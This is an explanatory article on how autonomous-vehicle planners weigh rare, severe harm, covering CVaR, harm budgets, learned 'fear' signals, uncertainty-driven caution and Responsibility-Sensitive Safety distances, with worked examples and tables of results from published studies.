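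But the participants may not have been risk-averse. The risk-neutral model used the leader's true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants. The whole range of braking probabilities inferred for the cautious driver is above the true 30%, so this person may have overestimated how often the leader braked. A risk-neutral model with the same mistaken belief might have predicted the driving just as well. The inferred probabilities are also hard to interpret as beliefs, because another participant often braked early, yet the method inferred that this person thought the leader was very unlikely to brake.

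Choices in the game are also weak evidence of how people weigh rare, severe harm. The leader braked about a third of the time, a simulated collision hurt nobody, and there were no pedestrians. To learn how people weigh a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a child, researchers would need to observe many more choices in situations where the probability varies.

### Predicting the whole distribution of costs

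Reinforcement learning can also make a planner risk-averse, without any human examples. The usual approach trains a network to predict the average total cost of each action from the current moment onward, which hides rare outcomes. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts how likely each total cost is:

Z(s, a) = c + Z(s′, a′)

Z(s, a) is the uncertain total cost of taking action a in situation s. It has the same distribution as the immediate cost c plus the uncertain total cost from the next situation s′ and action a′. A list of percentiles is a common way to represent this distribution. To learn the 99th percentile, training penalises an outcome above the prediction 99 times as much as one equally far below it, so the prediction settles where 1% of outcomes are higher. The planner can then estimate CVaR by averaging the highest percentiles.

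The network has to learn enough percentiles to represent a rare collision. Suppose it learns 100 evenly spaced percentiles for keeping speed past the van, with the highest at 99.5%. The collision affects only the top 0.1% of outcomes, so all 100 values are 0, and the CVaR estimate is also 0. With 1,000 percentiles, the highest value is 1,000 and the next nine are 0. Averaging these ten values gives the correct CVaR of 100. Even then, training must include enough collisions for the network to learn the top value.

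In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) argue that many risk-sensitive methods apply their risk measure to the reward for the whole task and do not specify how a vehicle should gradually change its driving in response to a specific warning, such as a sensor fault.

A simpler option is to predict only the average cost and how uncertain it is. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with several networks that predict the next few steps. The uncertainty combines the randomness each network predicts with the disagreement between them, and it counts for more when nearby vehicles are moving at very different speeds. The risk is 90% predicted cost and 10% uncertainty, with both scaled to between 0 and 1.

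Without the scaling, a rule like this would also favour slowing down for the van. With the standard deviation as the uncertainty, keeping speed has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 32, for a risk of about 4.1, compared with 1.8 for slowing down. But the rule isn't coherent, because it penalises unexpectedly low costs as well as high ones. A plan that costs 2 in 999 passes and nothing in the other one has a risk of about 1.805, slightly more than the 1.8 for a plan that always costs 2, even though the first plan never costs more than the second.

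### A budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from the other costs. An engineer sets a limit on the average harm, and the planner collects as much reward as it can within that limit. A common way to train it uses a multiplier, λ, which acts as the penalty on harm:

max over plans, min over λ ≥ 0: J − λ(D − η)

J is the average reward, D the average harm and η the budget. After each round of training, λ rises if D is above the budget and falls if D is below it, usually in proportion to the difference.

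For the van, keeping speed causes an average harm of 1, while slowing down causes no harm but loses 2 in time. Suppose the budget is 0.1 per pass and λ changes by half the difference between harm and budget. With λ at 0, the planner keeps its speed, and λ rises by 0.45 per round. After five rounds λ reaches 2.25, which makes the penalty for keeping speed larger than the lost time, so the planner slows down. With harm now at 0, λ falls by 0.05 per round until it drops below 2 and the planner keeps its speed again. Over time, the planner keeps its speed in about one round out of ten, which meets the budget of 0.1.

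The multiplier settles around 2, which has the same effect as raising the harm from 1,000 to 2,000. This method finds a penalty that meets the budget, so the engineer doesn't have to guess one. But it limits only average harm, so it isn't risk-averse as CVaR is. An engineer who wants that kind of risk-aversion can limit the CVaR of the harm instead.

Hu and colleagues tested several planners in simulated city traffic, at intersections with and without signals and on a long mixed route.

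| Planner | Average collision rate | Collision rate on the long route | Collisions during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 12% | 25% | 221 |
| The same algorithm with a multiplier | 10% | 18% | 165 |
| Hu and colleagues' planner | 4% | 6% | 94 |

The multiplier alone only slightly reduced the average collision rate, and results varied enough between training runs that the improvement could be due to chance. The planner from Hu and colleagues did much better, but it combines the multiplier with predictions of other vehicles' behaviour, the uncertainty term and adjustable safety margins. A 4% collision rate is also far too high for a real car, even in difficult traffic.

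Hu and colleagues note that methods with a multiplier often fail to eliminate violations, because the planner has fewer violations to learn from as it improves. The definition of harm also matters. In their tests, a collision at any speed and running a red light each have a cost of 1, so a scratched bumper counts as much against the budget as a pedestrian's death.

### Whose harm counts

Risk-aversion doesn't protect people if the planner's cost function omits harm to them. Suppose hitting the pedestrian has a cost of 1,000 for the pedestrian and 1 for the car's occupants. If the planner counts only the occupants, keeping speed has an average cost of 0.001, a CVaR over the worst 1% of 0.1 and a worst case of 1. Slowing down has a cost of 2, which is higher than all three, so even a planner that minimized the worst-case cost would keep its speed.

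Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained planners that counted either their own risk or everyone's. They multiply the probability of each collision by an estimate of the harm, which depends on how abruptly the collision changes each person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B:

Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × relative speed

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. So even if a planner weights everyone's harm equally, most of the harm it counts will be the pedestrian's.

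The cost for everyone's risk combines the average risk, the average difference between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Li and Okhrin trained the planners that use a multiplier on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 75 others. During training, they oversampled the moments that the network had predicted badly and gave those moments smaller weights to compensate.

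| What the planner limits | Harm budget | Risk to others | Own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Own risk | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Own risk | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Own risk | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Everyone's risk | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Having any risk limit made by far the biggest difference. Even the planner that limited only its own vehicle's risk was much safer for others than with no limit, presumably because most ways of avoiding a collision protect both sides. Counting everyone's risk lowered the risk to others further at all three risk budgets, and lowered the vehicle's own risk at two of them.

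This extra benefit is less certain than it looks, because the results varied widely between scenes and the same budget may be stricter when the cost covers everyone and includes the worst possible harm. The benefit also depended on the training method. When Li and Okhrin trained a version without the network's memory of past moments, counting everyone raised the risk to others at all three budgets.

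In one scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The planner without a risk limit tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, while the best planner that counted the risk to everyone stayed behind. The test was easier than real driving in one respect, because Li and Okhrin calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded future paths, with some random error added. The risk estimate therefore largely reflected even very surprising movements.

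The same manoeuvre may pose different risks to the vehicle and to the people around it, even if everyone's harm counts. A cyclist doesn't know where a car cutting in from their blind spot is going, even if the car's planner has already set its exact path. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that estimates the risk from both sides, including how uncertain others are about what the vehicle will do. It can minimise the vehicle's risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two, which they call collective risk.

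Tests of collective-risk minimisation covered 683 simulated scenes, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or highway driving. Compared with minimising only the vehicle's own risk, minimising collective risk raised its own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The ranges come from different assumptions about how well other road users could predict the vehicle's movements. In one T-junction scene, the vehicle turned before an approaching car when it minimised only its own risk, but waited when it minimised the risk to both. At the T-junctions, minimising collective risk reduced the distance travelled by only about 1%.

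Minimising only the risk to others put the vehicle at much greater risk and often made others little safer than minimising collective risk did. At the T-junctions, it also reduced the distance travelled by up to 11%.

These percentages are changes in a calculated cost, not in injuries. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of uncertainty by hand and simplified the calculation of how severe the harm to other road users would be. As a result, the differences in risk came mostly from uncertainty about movement and little from how badly each person would be hurt, which leaves out much of the difference between a cyclist's risk and a driver's.

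Averaging risk across road users can also understate the danger to a vulnerable one. Tolksdorf and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of other road users but don't divide the cost of falling behind schedule. With nine cars around a cyclist, the cyclist's risk counts only a tenth as much against progress as it would if the cyclist were alone. Li and Okhrin also average over everyone, but they include a separate term for the worst harm, which makes a high risk to one person less likely to be averaged out.

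The term that penalizes differences in risk between people can also make the planner choose a plan that is worse for some people and better for no one. Suppose one plan gives the occupants a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, and a second plan gives both 0.05. The first plan has an average risk of 0.03 and a difference of 0.04, while the second has an average of 0.05 and no difference. If the two terms have equal weight and we leave out the worst-harm term, the totals are 0.07 and 0.05, and the planner chooses the second plan because its total is lower.

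Li and Okhrin took these principles from an earlier planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that some of that planner's ethical principles were taken out of context and could directly conflict in some situations.

### Should vulnerable road users get extra weight?

Li and Okhrin weight all road users equally in their risk cost, but note that engineers could easily give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists. Their planner's separate driving reward already gives them somewhat more weight, deducting 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

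One argument for extra weight is that these road users bear so much of the harm. Li and Okhrin cite US figures of 7,522 pedestrians killed and more than 67,000 injured in 2022. Another argument is that extra weight is fairer, because the occupants chose the trip and benefit from it, while a pedestrian is put in danger without benefiting. Some people seem to accept this in their own driving. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite research by Krügel and Uhl in which people took on some risk to benefit others. Extra weight could also make up for errors in the risk estimate, for example if the planner underestimates how often children run into the road.

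The main argument against weighting harm to pedestrians more heavily is that a good estimate of harm already includes their vulnerability, as the example with the 1,500 kg car shows. Extra weight counts that vulnerability twice, and treats an equally bad injury as less important if it happens inside a car. Like extra room for children, it also works only if the perception software recognises who is there.

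Passengers may object too. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured vehicles that protect their occupants whatever the consequences. If people refuse to ride in vehicles that don't prioritise their occupants, any safety benefit of those vehicles is lost.

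Most everyday decisions, however, don't require a choice between people. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about an automated vehicle that comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line it isn't allowed to cross. Its passenger will be on time for an important meeting only if the vehicle keeps its speed. The experts consistently put safety first, and traded it off mainly against efficiency, comfort and traffic law. In this case, protecting the cyclist makes the passenger late but doesn't injure anyone else.

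In cases like this, engineers don't need a special weight for vulnerable road users. If they multiply everyone's injury costs by ten, the car slows down for the van when the chance of a collision is above 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 500. The pedestrian benefits because the pedestrian is the one in danger. Similarly, a car can slow down more for a child because the child is more likely to run out, so engineers don't have to value a child's life above an adult's.

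Weighting one person's harm more heavily changes the decision only when protecting that person endangers someone else. Suppose moving toward the oncoming lane would lower a cyclist's expected harm by 3 and raise the occupants' by 5. With equal weights, the car stays where it is. If the cyclist's harm counts double, the car moves over, and the total unweighted expected harm rises by 2. Someone who thinks the occupants should bear more of the risk of their own trip might accept that. But the extra danger could instead fall on people in an oncoming car, who didn't choose that trip either. The fairness argument therefore supports giving less weight to the vehicle's own occupants, rather than giving pedestrians and cyclists more weight than everyone else outside the vehicle.

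## Can a machine learn something like fear?

A planner that weighs injuries correctly may still respond too late if it is penalized for them only on impact. Several researchers have therefore added an internal signal that rises before any harm occurs. Some call this signal fear, because a frightened driver also slows down before anyone gets hurt.

### A fixed cost and a critic that predicts it

In the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a machine that chooses its actions to minimise its own discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that this discomfort has two parts, which we can write as:

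C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) is the intrinsic cost of the current state s, such as damage to the machine or a breach of a built-in rule. Engineers hard-wire it, and training can't change it. TC(s) is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic costs. In slides by LeCun (2022), a short-term memory stores each state with its intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to predict later costs from earlier states. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun as saying that the intrinsic cost is fixed to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour.

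The critic is the part that could make a car respond urgently. Suppose hitting someone has an intrinsic cost of 1,000 and everything else costs 0. As the car approaches a parked van, its intrinsic cost is 0 whether or not someone is about to step out. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000, an accurate critic predicts a cost of 1, which is a small reason to slow down early. If a pedestrian then steps out and the chance rises to 50%, the prediction jumps to 500 before the car has hit anyone. LeCun likens the intrinsic cost to pain and the critic's predictions to fear.

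However, a critic that predicts the average cost still lets the car keep its speed past the van if slowing down has a cost of 2. It would also predict a cost of 0 if its memory contained no collisions. Because hitting a pedestrian does little damage to a car, engineers would have to include harm to other people in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper was a proposal and included no driving experiments.

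### Learning from a driver's pulse

A critic must be trained on examples of harm, but people get nervous even when nothing goes wrong. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse at the fingertip. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used this response to train a simulated car.

Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering through a simulated maze of walls and ramps with a pulse sensor on one finger. In one recording, the pulse began to weaken before the driver hit a wall. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view. They then added its prediction to the reward for a car that learned by trial and error:

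r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, which was to drive fast, get far from the start or reach a goal. A collision ended the attempt with a reward of −10. The term r̃ is the predicted pulse strength, so the total reward is lower for views that would make a driver nervous. The weight λ sets the balance between r and r̃.

Over ten training runs, the car learned its task faster with a mixture, such as λ = 0.25, than with the task reward alone. Low values of λ also made it avoid collisions sooner, but when nearly all the reward came from the pulse, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. McDuff and Kapoor then tried λ = 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of the current attempt, so the car learned from the pulse alone at first and almost entirely from the task after 100 attempts. It drove longer without a collision than with λ fixed at 0.25.

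The network might have learned only to measure the distance to the nearest wall. To check this, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with 1 − exp(−distance). The car trained with the pulse network earned more task reward and lasted longer before colliding than the car trained with the formula. They suggest that the network also learned about context, such as the danger of turning at high speed. But they compared it with only one distance formula, on one task and with one value of λ.

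The network was also less accurate than a comparison with random guesses suggests. For the driver whose network was used in these tests, its typical error was 0.189, compared with 0.339 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly lower than the network's. The network may still have ranked safe and dangerous views correctly. Networks trained on the other drivers had smaller errors and led to similar results.

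The maze contained no people, so the experiment could not test whether a driver's pulse reacts more to a child at the kerb than to a wall.

### Predicted harm plus uncertainty

Later driving systems calculate fear instead of measuring it in people. An early version was *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), or FNI-RL, which was inspired by the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. According to *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), FNI-RL trains a driver to collect reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and trains an adversary to maximize that fear.

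Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, developed a method called SAGE. Several networks predict what will happen next, and fear combines their predictions:

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Here, ĉ is the predicted probability of a collision or other safety violation, and σ̂ is the uncertainty, scaled to be comparable with ĉ. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. With β = 0.8, a predicted probability of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.8 give a fear of 0.40.

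Hu and colleagues intend σ̂ to represent gaps in what the networks have learned, but their formula averages the spread that each network predicts and leaves out the differences between the networks' predictions. Suppose three networks predict that a cyclist will be 1, 2 and 3 m away, each with a spread of 0.1 m. The predictions differ by up to 2 m, but before scaling, the formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.1 m.

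SAGE keeps average fear below a limit F₀, using the same kind of multiplier that constrained reinforcement learning uses to enforce a harm budget. It also hands control to an expert, which can be a person or another planner, whenever fear exceeds a threshold:

τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ, which Hu and colleagues call curiosity, is high when the networks have recently predicted events badly. If the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6, it is 0.5 when ρ is 0.25 and 0.3 when ρ is 0.75. A fear of 0.40 therefore triggers a takeover only when ρ is 0.75, in the less familiar situation. SAGE then learns from what the expert did, giving more weight to actions it rates above its own.

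The takeovers matter more for urgency than the limit on average fear, because one moment of maximum fear among 1,000 calm ones raises the average by only 0.001.

Hu and colleagues tested SAGE in simulated traffic based on Waymo's recordings. In the adversarial version, they altered the other vehicles' behaviour to create more danger, for example by cutting in front of the car. These are the results for 100 scenes that they had kept out of training:

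| Planner | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions in adversarial traffic | Average speed in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 43.8% | 8.4 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.1 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 7.9 m/s |

SAGE collided much less often and was only slightly slower, so it didn't become safer just by slowing down. But during training it also had an expert that could take over and that it could learn from. The expert was an ordinary reinforcement-learning planner, so copying it may not explain the whole improvement.

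The expert gave SAGE a bigger advantage in a test where the car switched to an unfamiliar route after 1,000 drives. SAGE's success rate fell less than the other methods' rates and recovered faster, but its expert on the new route was a planner that had already been trained on that route.

Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE on a small indoor robot, with 20 trials on each of four courses. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 47 for standard reinforcement learning and 70 for HG-DAgger, a method that learns from expert corrections without a fear signal. Expert help may therefore account for much of the gain, although the fear signal may have contributed to SAGE's 10 additional successes.

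### Switching to an emergency planner

Brain-SAD uses almost the same formula for fear and, like SAGE, can apply it to several imagined steps into the future. But it uses the result to choose which of two planners drives. One handles ordinary traffic and balances reward against predicted harm, and the other handles emergencies. The choice depends on running totals for nervousness (N) and calmness (K):

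N_t = η_N N_{t−1} + γ_N F_t

K_t = η_K K_{t−1} + γ_K (1 − F_t)

Training sets the constants that control how slowly the nervousness and calmness totals fade (η) and how quickly they grow (γ). The emergency planner takes over when nervousness exceeds calmness.

Suppose all four constants are 0.5, the totals have equal weight, and fear has been steady at 0.1. Nervousness is then 0.1 and calmness 0.9. If fear jumps to 0.9, both totals are 0.5 after one step. After two steps, or 0.2 s at ten steps per second, nervousness is 0.7 and calmness 0.3, so the emergency planner is in control. Like the build-up of surprise in Schumann and colleagues' model of human drivers, the running totals can filter out a brief false alarm but delay the response to a real one.

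The emergency planner calculates how hard the car must brake for each nearby vehicle that is dangerously close:

b = u²/(2(d − d_min))

Here u is the speed at which the gap is closing, d is the distance and d_min is the smallest acceptable gap. The formula is the usual one for braking distance, rearranged to give deceleration. A car closing at 8 m/s from 10 m away, with a minimum gap of 2 m, must brake at 4 m/s². The planner uses the highest value among the nearby vehicles.

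Rong and colleagues tested the system at simulated junctions without traffic lights, where all the other road users were vehicles. They also removed parts of it to see what each contributed. At one of the junctions, the results were:

| Version | Drives without a collision | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.6% | 22.3 s |
| Ordinary planner only | 97.3% | 29.8 s |
| Emergency planner only | 93.3% | 23.3 s |
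| Both planners, chosen at random | 96.0% | 28.6 s |

Each version made 450 drives, so the full system avoided only one more collision than the ordinary planner alone. The main benefit of switching planners was a faster trip.

At the busiest junction, Brain-SAD finished 97.1% of its drives without a collision, compared with 93.5% for FNI-RL. On a route with six junctions in a row, the figures were 94.0% and 92.2%.

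Brain-SAD's driving was not especially cautious, though. At the junction in the table, its median time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changed course or speed) was about 1.0 s, shorter than for nine of the 14 rival methods. Rong and colleagues themselves call its speeding "somewhat aggressive". Brain-SAD finished faster and had fewer collisions, but a cyclist might still find its driving frightening.

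### Turning doubt into caution

A planner's cost function can also be uncertain. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning handles this badly when something never appears in the training data. If the data contains no mud, the average amount of mud is zero on both the human drivers' paths and the model's. The gradient for the mud weight is then zero, so the weight stays at its starting value.

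*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by keeping many possible rewards. Grass, mud and asphalt could each have a reward of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 combinations. The method calculates how probable each combination is given the human driving. If a terrain's four possible rewards are almost equally probable, the robot assumes the lowest, −2. Otherwise it uses the average.

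A simulated off-road robot learned from driving that stayed almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud, and was then sent on three routes with mud.

| Method | Share of route 1 in mud | Share of route 2 in mud | Share of route 3 in mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Many rewards, all equally likely at first | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Many rewards, with an initial preference among terrains | 6% | 0% | 0% |

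The caution had a price on the second route, where avoiding the mud made the trip about 60% longer.

But the rule for high uncertainty never applied. Ellis and colleagues measured uncertainty from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.99, while mud reached only 0.981. The robot avoided mud because mud's average reward was negative, and that average depended heavily on which reward values the researchers allowed. The four values average −0.5 before any training, so an unfamiliar terrain starts with a negative average reward. With a threshold of 0.95 and no initial preference, the rule would have applied to mud, but also to grass.

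In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) used disagreement between networks instead. They trained 16 networks on about an hour of off-road driving, and each network gave every patch of ground its own cost. They combined these costs using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which can average only the highest ones. If 14 networks give a patch of tall grass a cost of 2 and the other two give it 10, the average is 3, but the average of the highest eighth is 10, so a cautious vehicle goes around.

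Triest and colleagues tested this on a real all-terrain vehicle on a 1.6 km course. A safety driver intervened seven times when the vehicle used a simple map of obstacles. With the learned costs, the driver intervened three times when the vehicle used the average cost, four times when it used the highest costs and four times when it used the lowest. The cautious setting, which used the highest costs, made the vehicle avoid moderately tall grass and drive a little more slowly, but didn't reduce interventions further. With so few interventions, the differences between these settings could easily be due to chance. They say that choosing the right level of caution remains an open problem.

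Disagreement among the networks could help a car leave more room for an unfamiliar road user, such as someone on an unusual mobility scooter. It would help less with a hidden child, because if none of the networks has learned that children step out from behind vans, they may all predict that the road is clear.

### Finding an extra margin by search

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) searches for a cost function that produces a warning, instead of calculating the warning from predictions. It starts from a problem in constrained reinforcement learning, where simulated robots kept entering forbidden areas even with a harm budget of zero.

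Neither of the simpler remedies tried first worked well for both training algorithms. Setting the budget below zero stopped one algorithm's violations but sharply reduced its task performance, and it made little difference to the other algorithm. When every movement towards a hazard carried a cost, the second algorithm did well, while the first avoided violations but performed its task badly.

He and his colleagues searched for a cost function through a process like breeding, starting with 50 random ones. Each was a tiny network with 41 adjustable numbers, and its only input was distance readings for the hazards. They added each function to the original cost and trained robots with both algorithms. They then kept the 10% of functions that led to the fewest violations, using task reward to choose among those that led to no violations, and made altered copies for the next round.

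The best function eliminated violations in the environment used for the search and in three others with different tasks or obstacles. It also worked on a simulated wheeled robot. On a four-legged robot, it worked with only one of the algorithms, because the other never learned to walk usefully. Task reward was lower with the function than without it.

A map of the function showed that it added a margin around each hazard, penalizing the robot for being close to the hazard as well as inside it. The robots still sometimes entered this margin, but they stayed out of the hazard. He and his colleagues then tried setting margins by hand. Tripling the margin also eliminated violations, but the robot earned much less task reward than with the function they had found.

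This is good evidence that the shape of a warning matters as well as its size. But each round of the search required about 100 training runs, and all of them involved violations that a real car couldn't be allowed to commit. Also, none of the obstacles in the tests were people who might step into the robot's path.

### Does calling it fear add anything?

The word "fear" makes no difference to the mathematics. In 2025, Hu, Hu and colleagues published a game-theoretic planner that also used a weighted sum of predicted cost and uncertainty, but they called it risk. Brain-SAD's calm and nervous signals are named after serotonin and norepinephrine, two brain chemicals, but the equations would work the same way with any other names. McDuff and Kapoor state that they weren't trying to model biology.

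The analogy may still suggest useful designs, such as a separate fast route for emergencies. To show that fear improves on an ordinary penalty, researchers would need to train the same planner with each, using the same expert help, and compare collisions at similar speeds. None of these experiments meets all those conditions. When Rong and colleagues removed the fear cost from their ordinary planner, the share of collision-free drives at the junction in the table fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. But this cost combined fear with a standard prediction of future harm, so the drop can't be attributed to fear alone.

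McDuff and Kapoor's signal seems most likely to add something new, because it contains information from people's bodies that a record of collisions doesn't. The networks in SAGE and Brain-SAD learn to predict harm from recorded violations, so they still need enough examples of rare dangers. Hu and colleagues warn that SAGE's fear signal may be too high or too low when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, which could make takeovers late or unnecessary.

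None of these methods was tested on public roads, and only SAGE was tested with a pedestrian, who walked out from in front of a parked truck in a simulation. A car trained with standard reinforcement learning still hit the pedestrian after long training, while SAGE learned to respond more safely with help from an expert trained on human driving. SAGE's input was the distance to the nearest object in each of 36 directions, the car's speed and the position of its goal. A single set of these readings wasn't enough to reliably distinguish a child, an adult and a post. SAGE also chose a new action only every 0.5 s, during which a car at 25 mph travels 5.6 m.

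## What can a margin set by engineers guarantee that a learned cost cannot?

A fear signal increases the planner's penalty for danger, but a large enough gain can still outweigh it. To rule out a manoeuvre regardless of the gain, engineers need a constraint.

### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a planner adds a penalty of 4 for passing a cyclist at 0.8 m instead of 1.5 m, and 1 for every second spent waiting behind. The car waits if the oncoming lane will be clear in three seconds, but squeezes past if that will take ten. With 1.5 m as a constraint, the car waits however long it takes. The harm budget in constrained reinforcement learning is a weaker guarantee because it limits average harm, so a single drive can exceed it.

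Engineers can easily set a penalty far too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked nine published reward functions by comparing a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher reward.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function favoured staying parked. Suppose a planner gets 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 10 for a crash. A completed trip is worth 10, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 10 = −5, and staying parked is worth 0. If p is the share of trips the car completes, driving and parking are equally good when:

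10p − 5(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3

This planner would choose driving over staying parked even if it crashed on six trips out of ten. For it to drive only if it crashed less than once in 100,000 trips, the crash penalty would have to be about a million. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would score better than staying parked at crash rates up to about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

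With a crash penalty of a million, a planner may learn never to move, because it crashes often early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Even a well-chosen penalty cannot guarantee that a particular trip will be safe, and retraining can change how a learned cost weighs danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that changing one line of planning code could introduce a new failure, so engineers would have to collect evidence from billions of test miles again. They wanted a safety rule that engineers could prove correct once and then use with any planner.

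### A following distance with a proof

Their model, which they developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where the view is limited, into formulas. The minimum distance for following another car is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

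If the result is negative, d is 0. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest the front car could reasonably brake.

The first three terms of the formula add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, if it was speeding up when the front car began to brake. The last term is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

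Suppose both cars are doing 15 m/s (34 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m, or about 1.7 s of driving. Different assumptions about braking change it a lot:

| Hardest braking by the front car | Least braking by the rear car | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 28.5 m |
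| No limit | 4 m/s² | 39.8 m |

If the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. This rule provably prevents collisions if the car starts with a safe gap. When the gap first becomes too short, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop, even if the front car brakes at b_max. Each unsafe period therefore ends without a collision, with either a safe gap or the rear car stationary, and the same argument applies to the next.

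*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and described how to turn the proven model into Python code so that the proof still holds for the code.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. When several cars are nearby, the vehicle works out the acceleration each one allows and obeys the strictest limit.

A learned cost cannot provide a guarantee like the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) proof, because nobody can show that the network gives every unsafe gap a high enough cost. But the RSS proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, b_max. Setting b_max very high avoids this, but then the car has to treat every moving car ahead as if it could stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set values such as b_max.

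### Pedestrians and blocked views

For pedestrians, RSS uses different values and adds rules about priority. On a typical residential street, the pedestrian has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that someone standing in the road accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at the same rate. The pedestrian could move 0.25 m while speeding up and another 0.25 m while stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a 0.5 m radius around them.

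For someone running at 10 km/h, they say cars should not enter the runner's path less than about 15 m ahead, but their own formula and values give only about 5 m.

Both distances are based on the assumption that the pedestrian notices the danger and stops, but a child chasing a ball may do neither. The robotic wheelchair had a similar problem when it relied on a distracted pedestrian to help avoid a collision.

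Cars have priority on a fast road with a pavement or when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, and RSS allows them to assume that the pedestrian won't suddenly run into the road. If someone steps out anyway while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the distance is already too short and the car hits them, it isn't responsible under RSS. In these cases, RSS guarantees only that the car won't be to blame by the model's own definition, not that it won't hit anyone.

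Where its view is blocked, the car must allow for a road user in any hidden spot, moving at any reasonable speed. Without a limit on the assumed speed, the car could never pull out from beside a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching.

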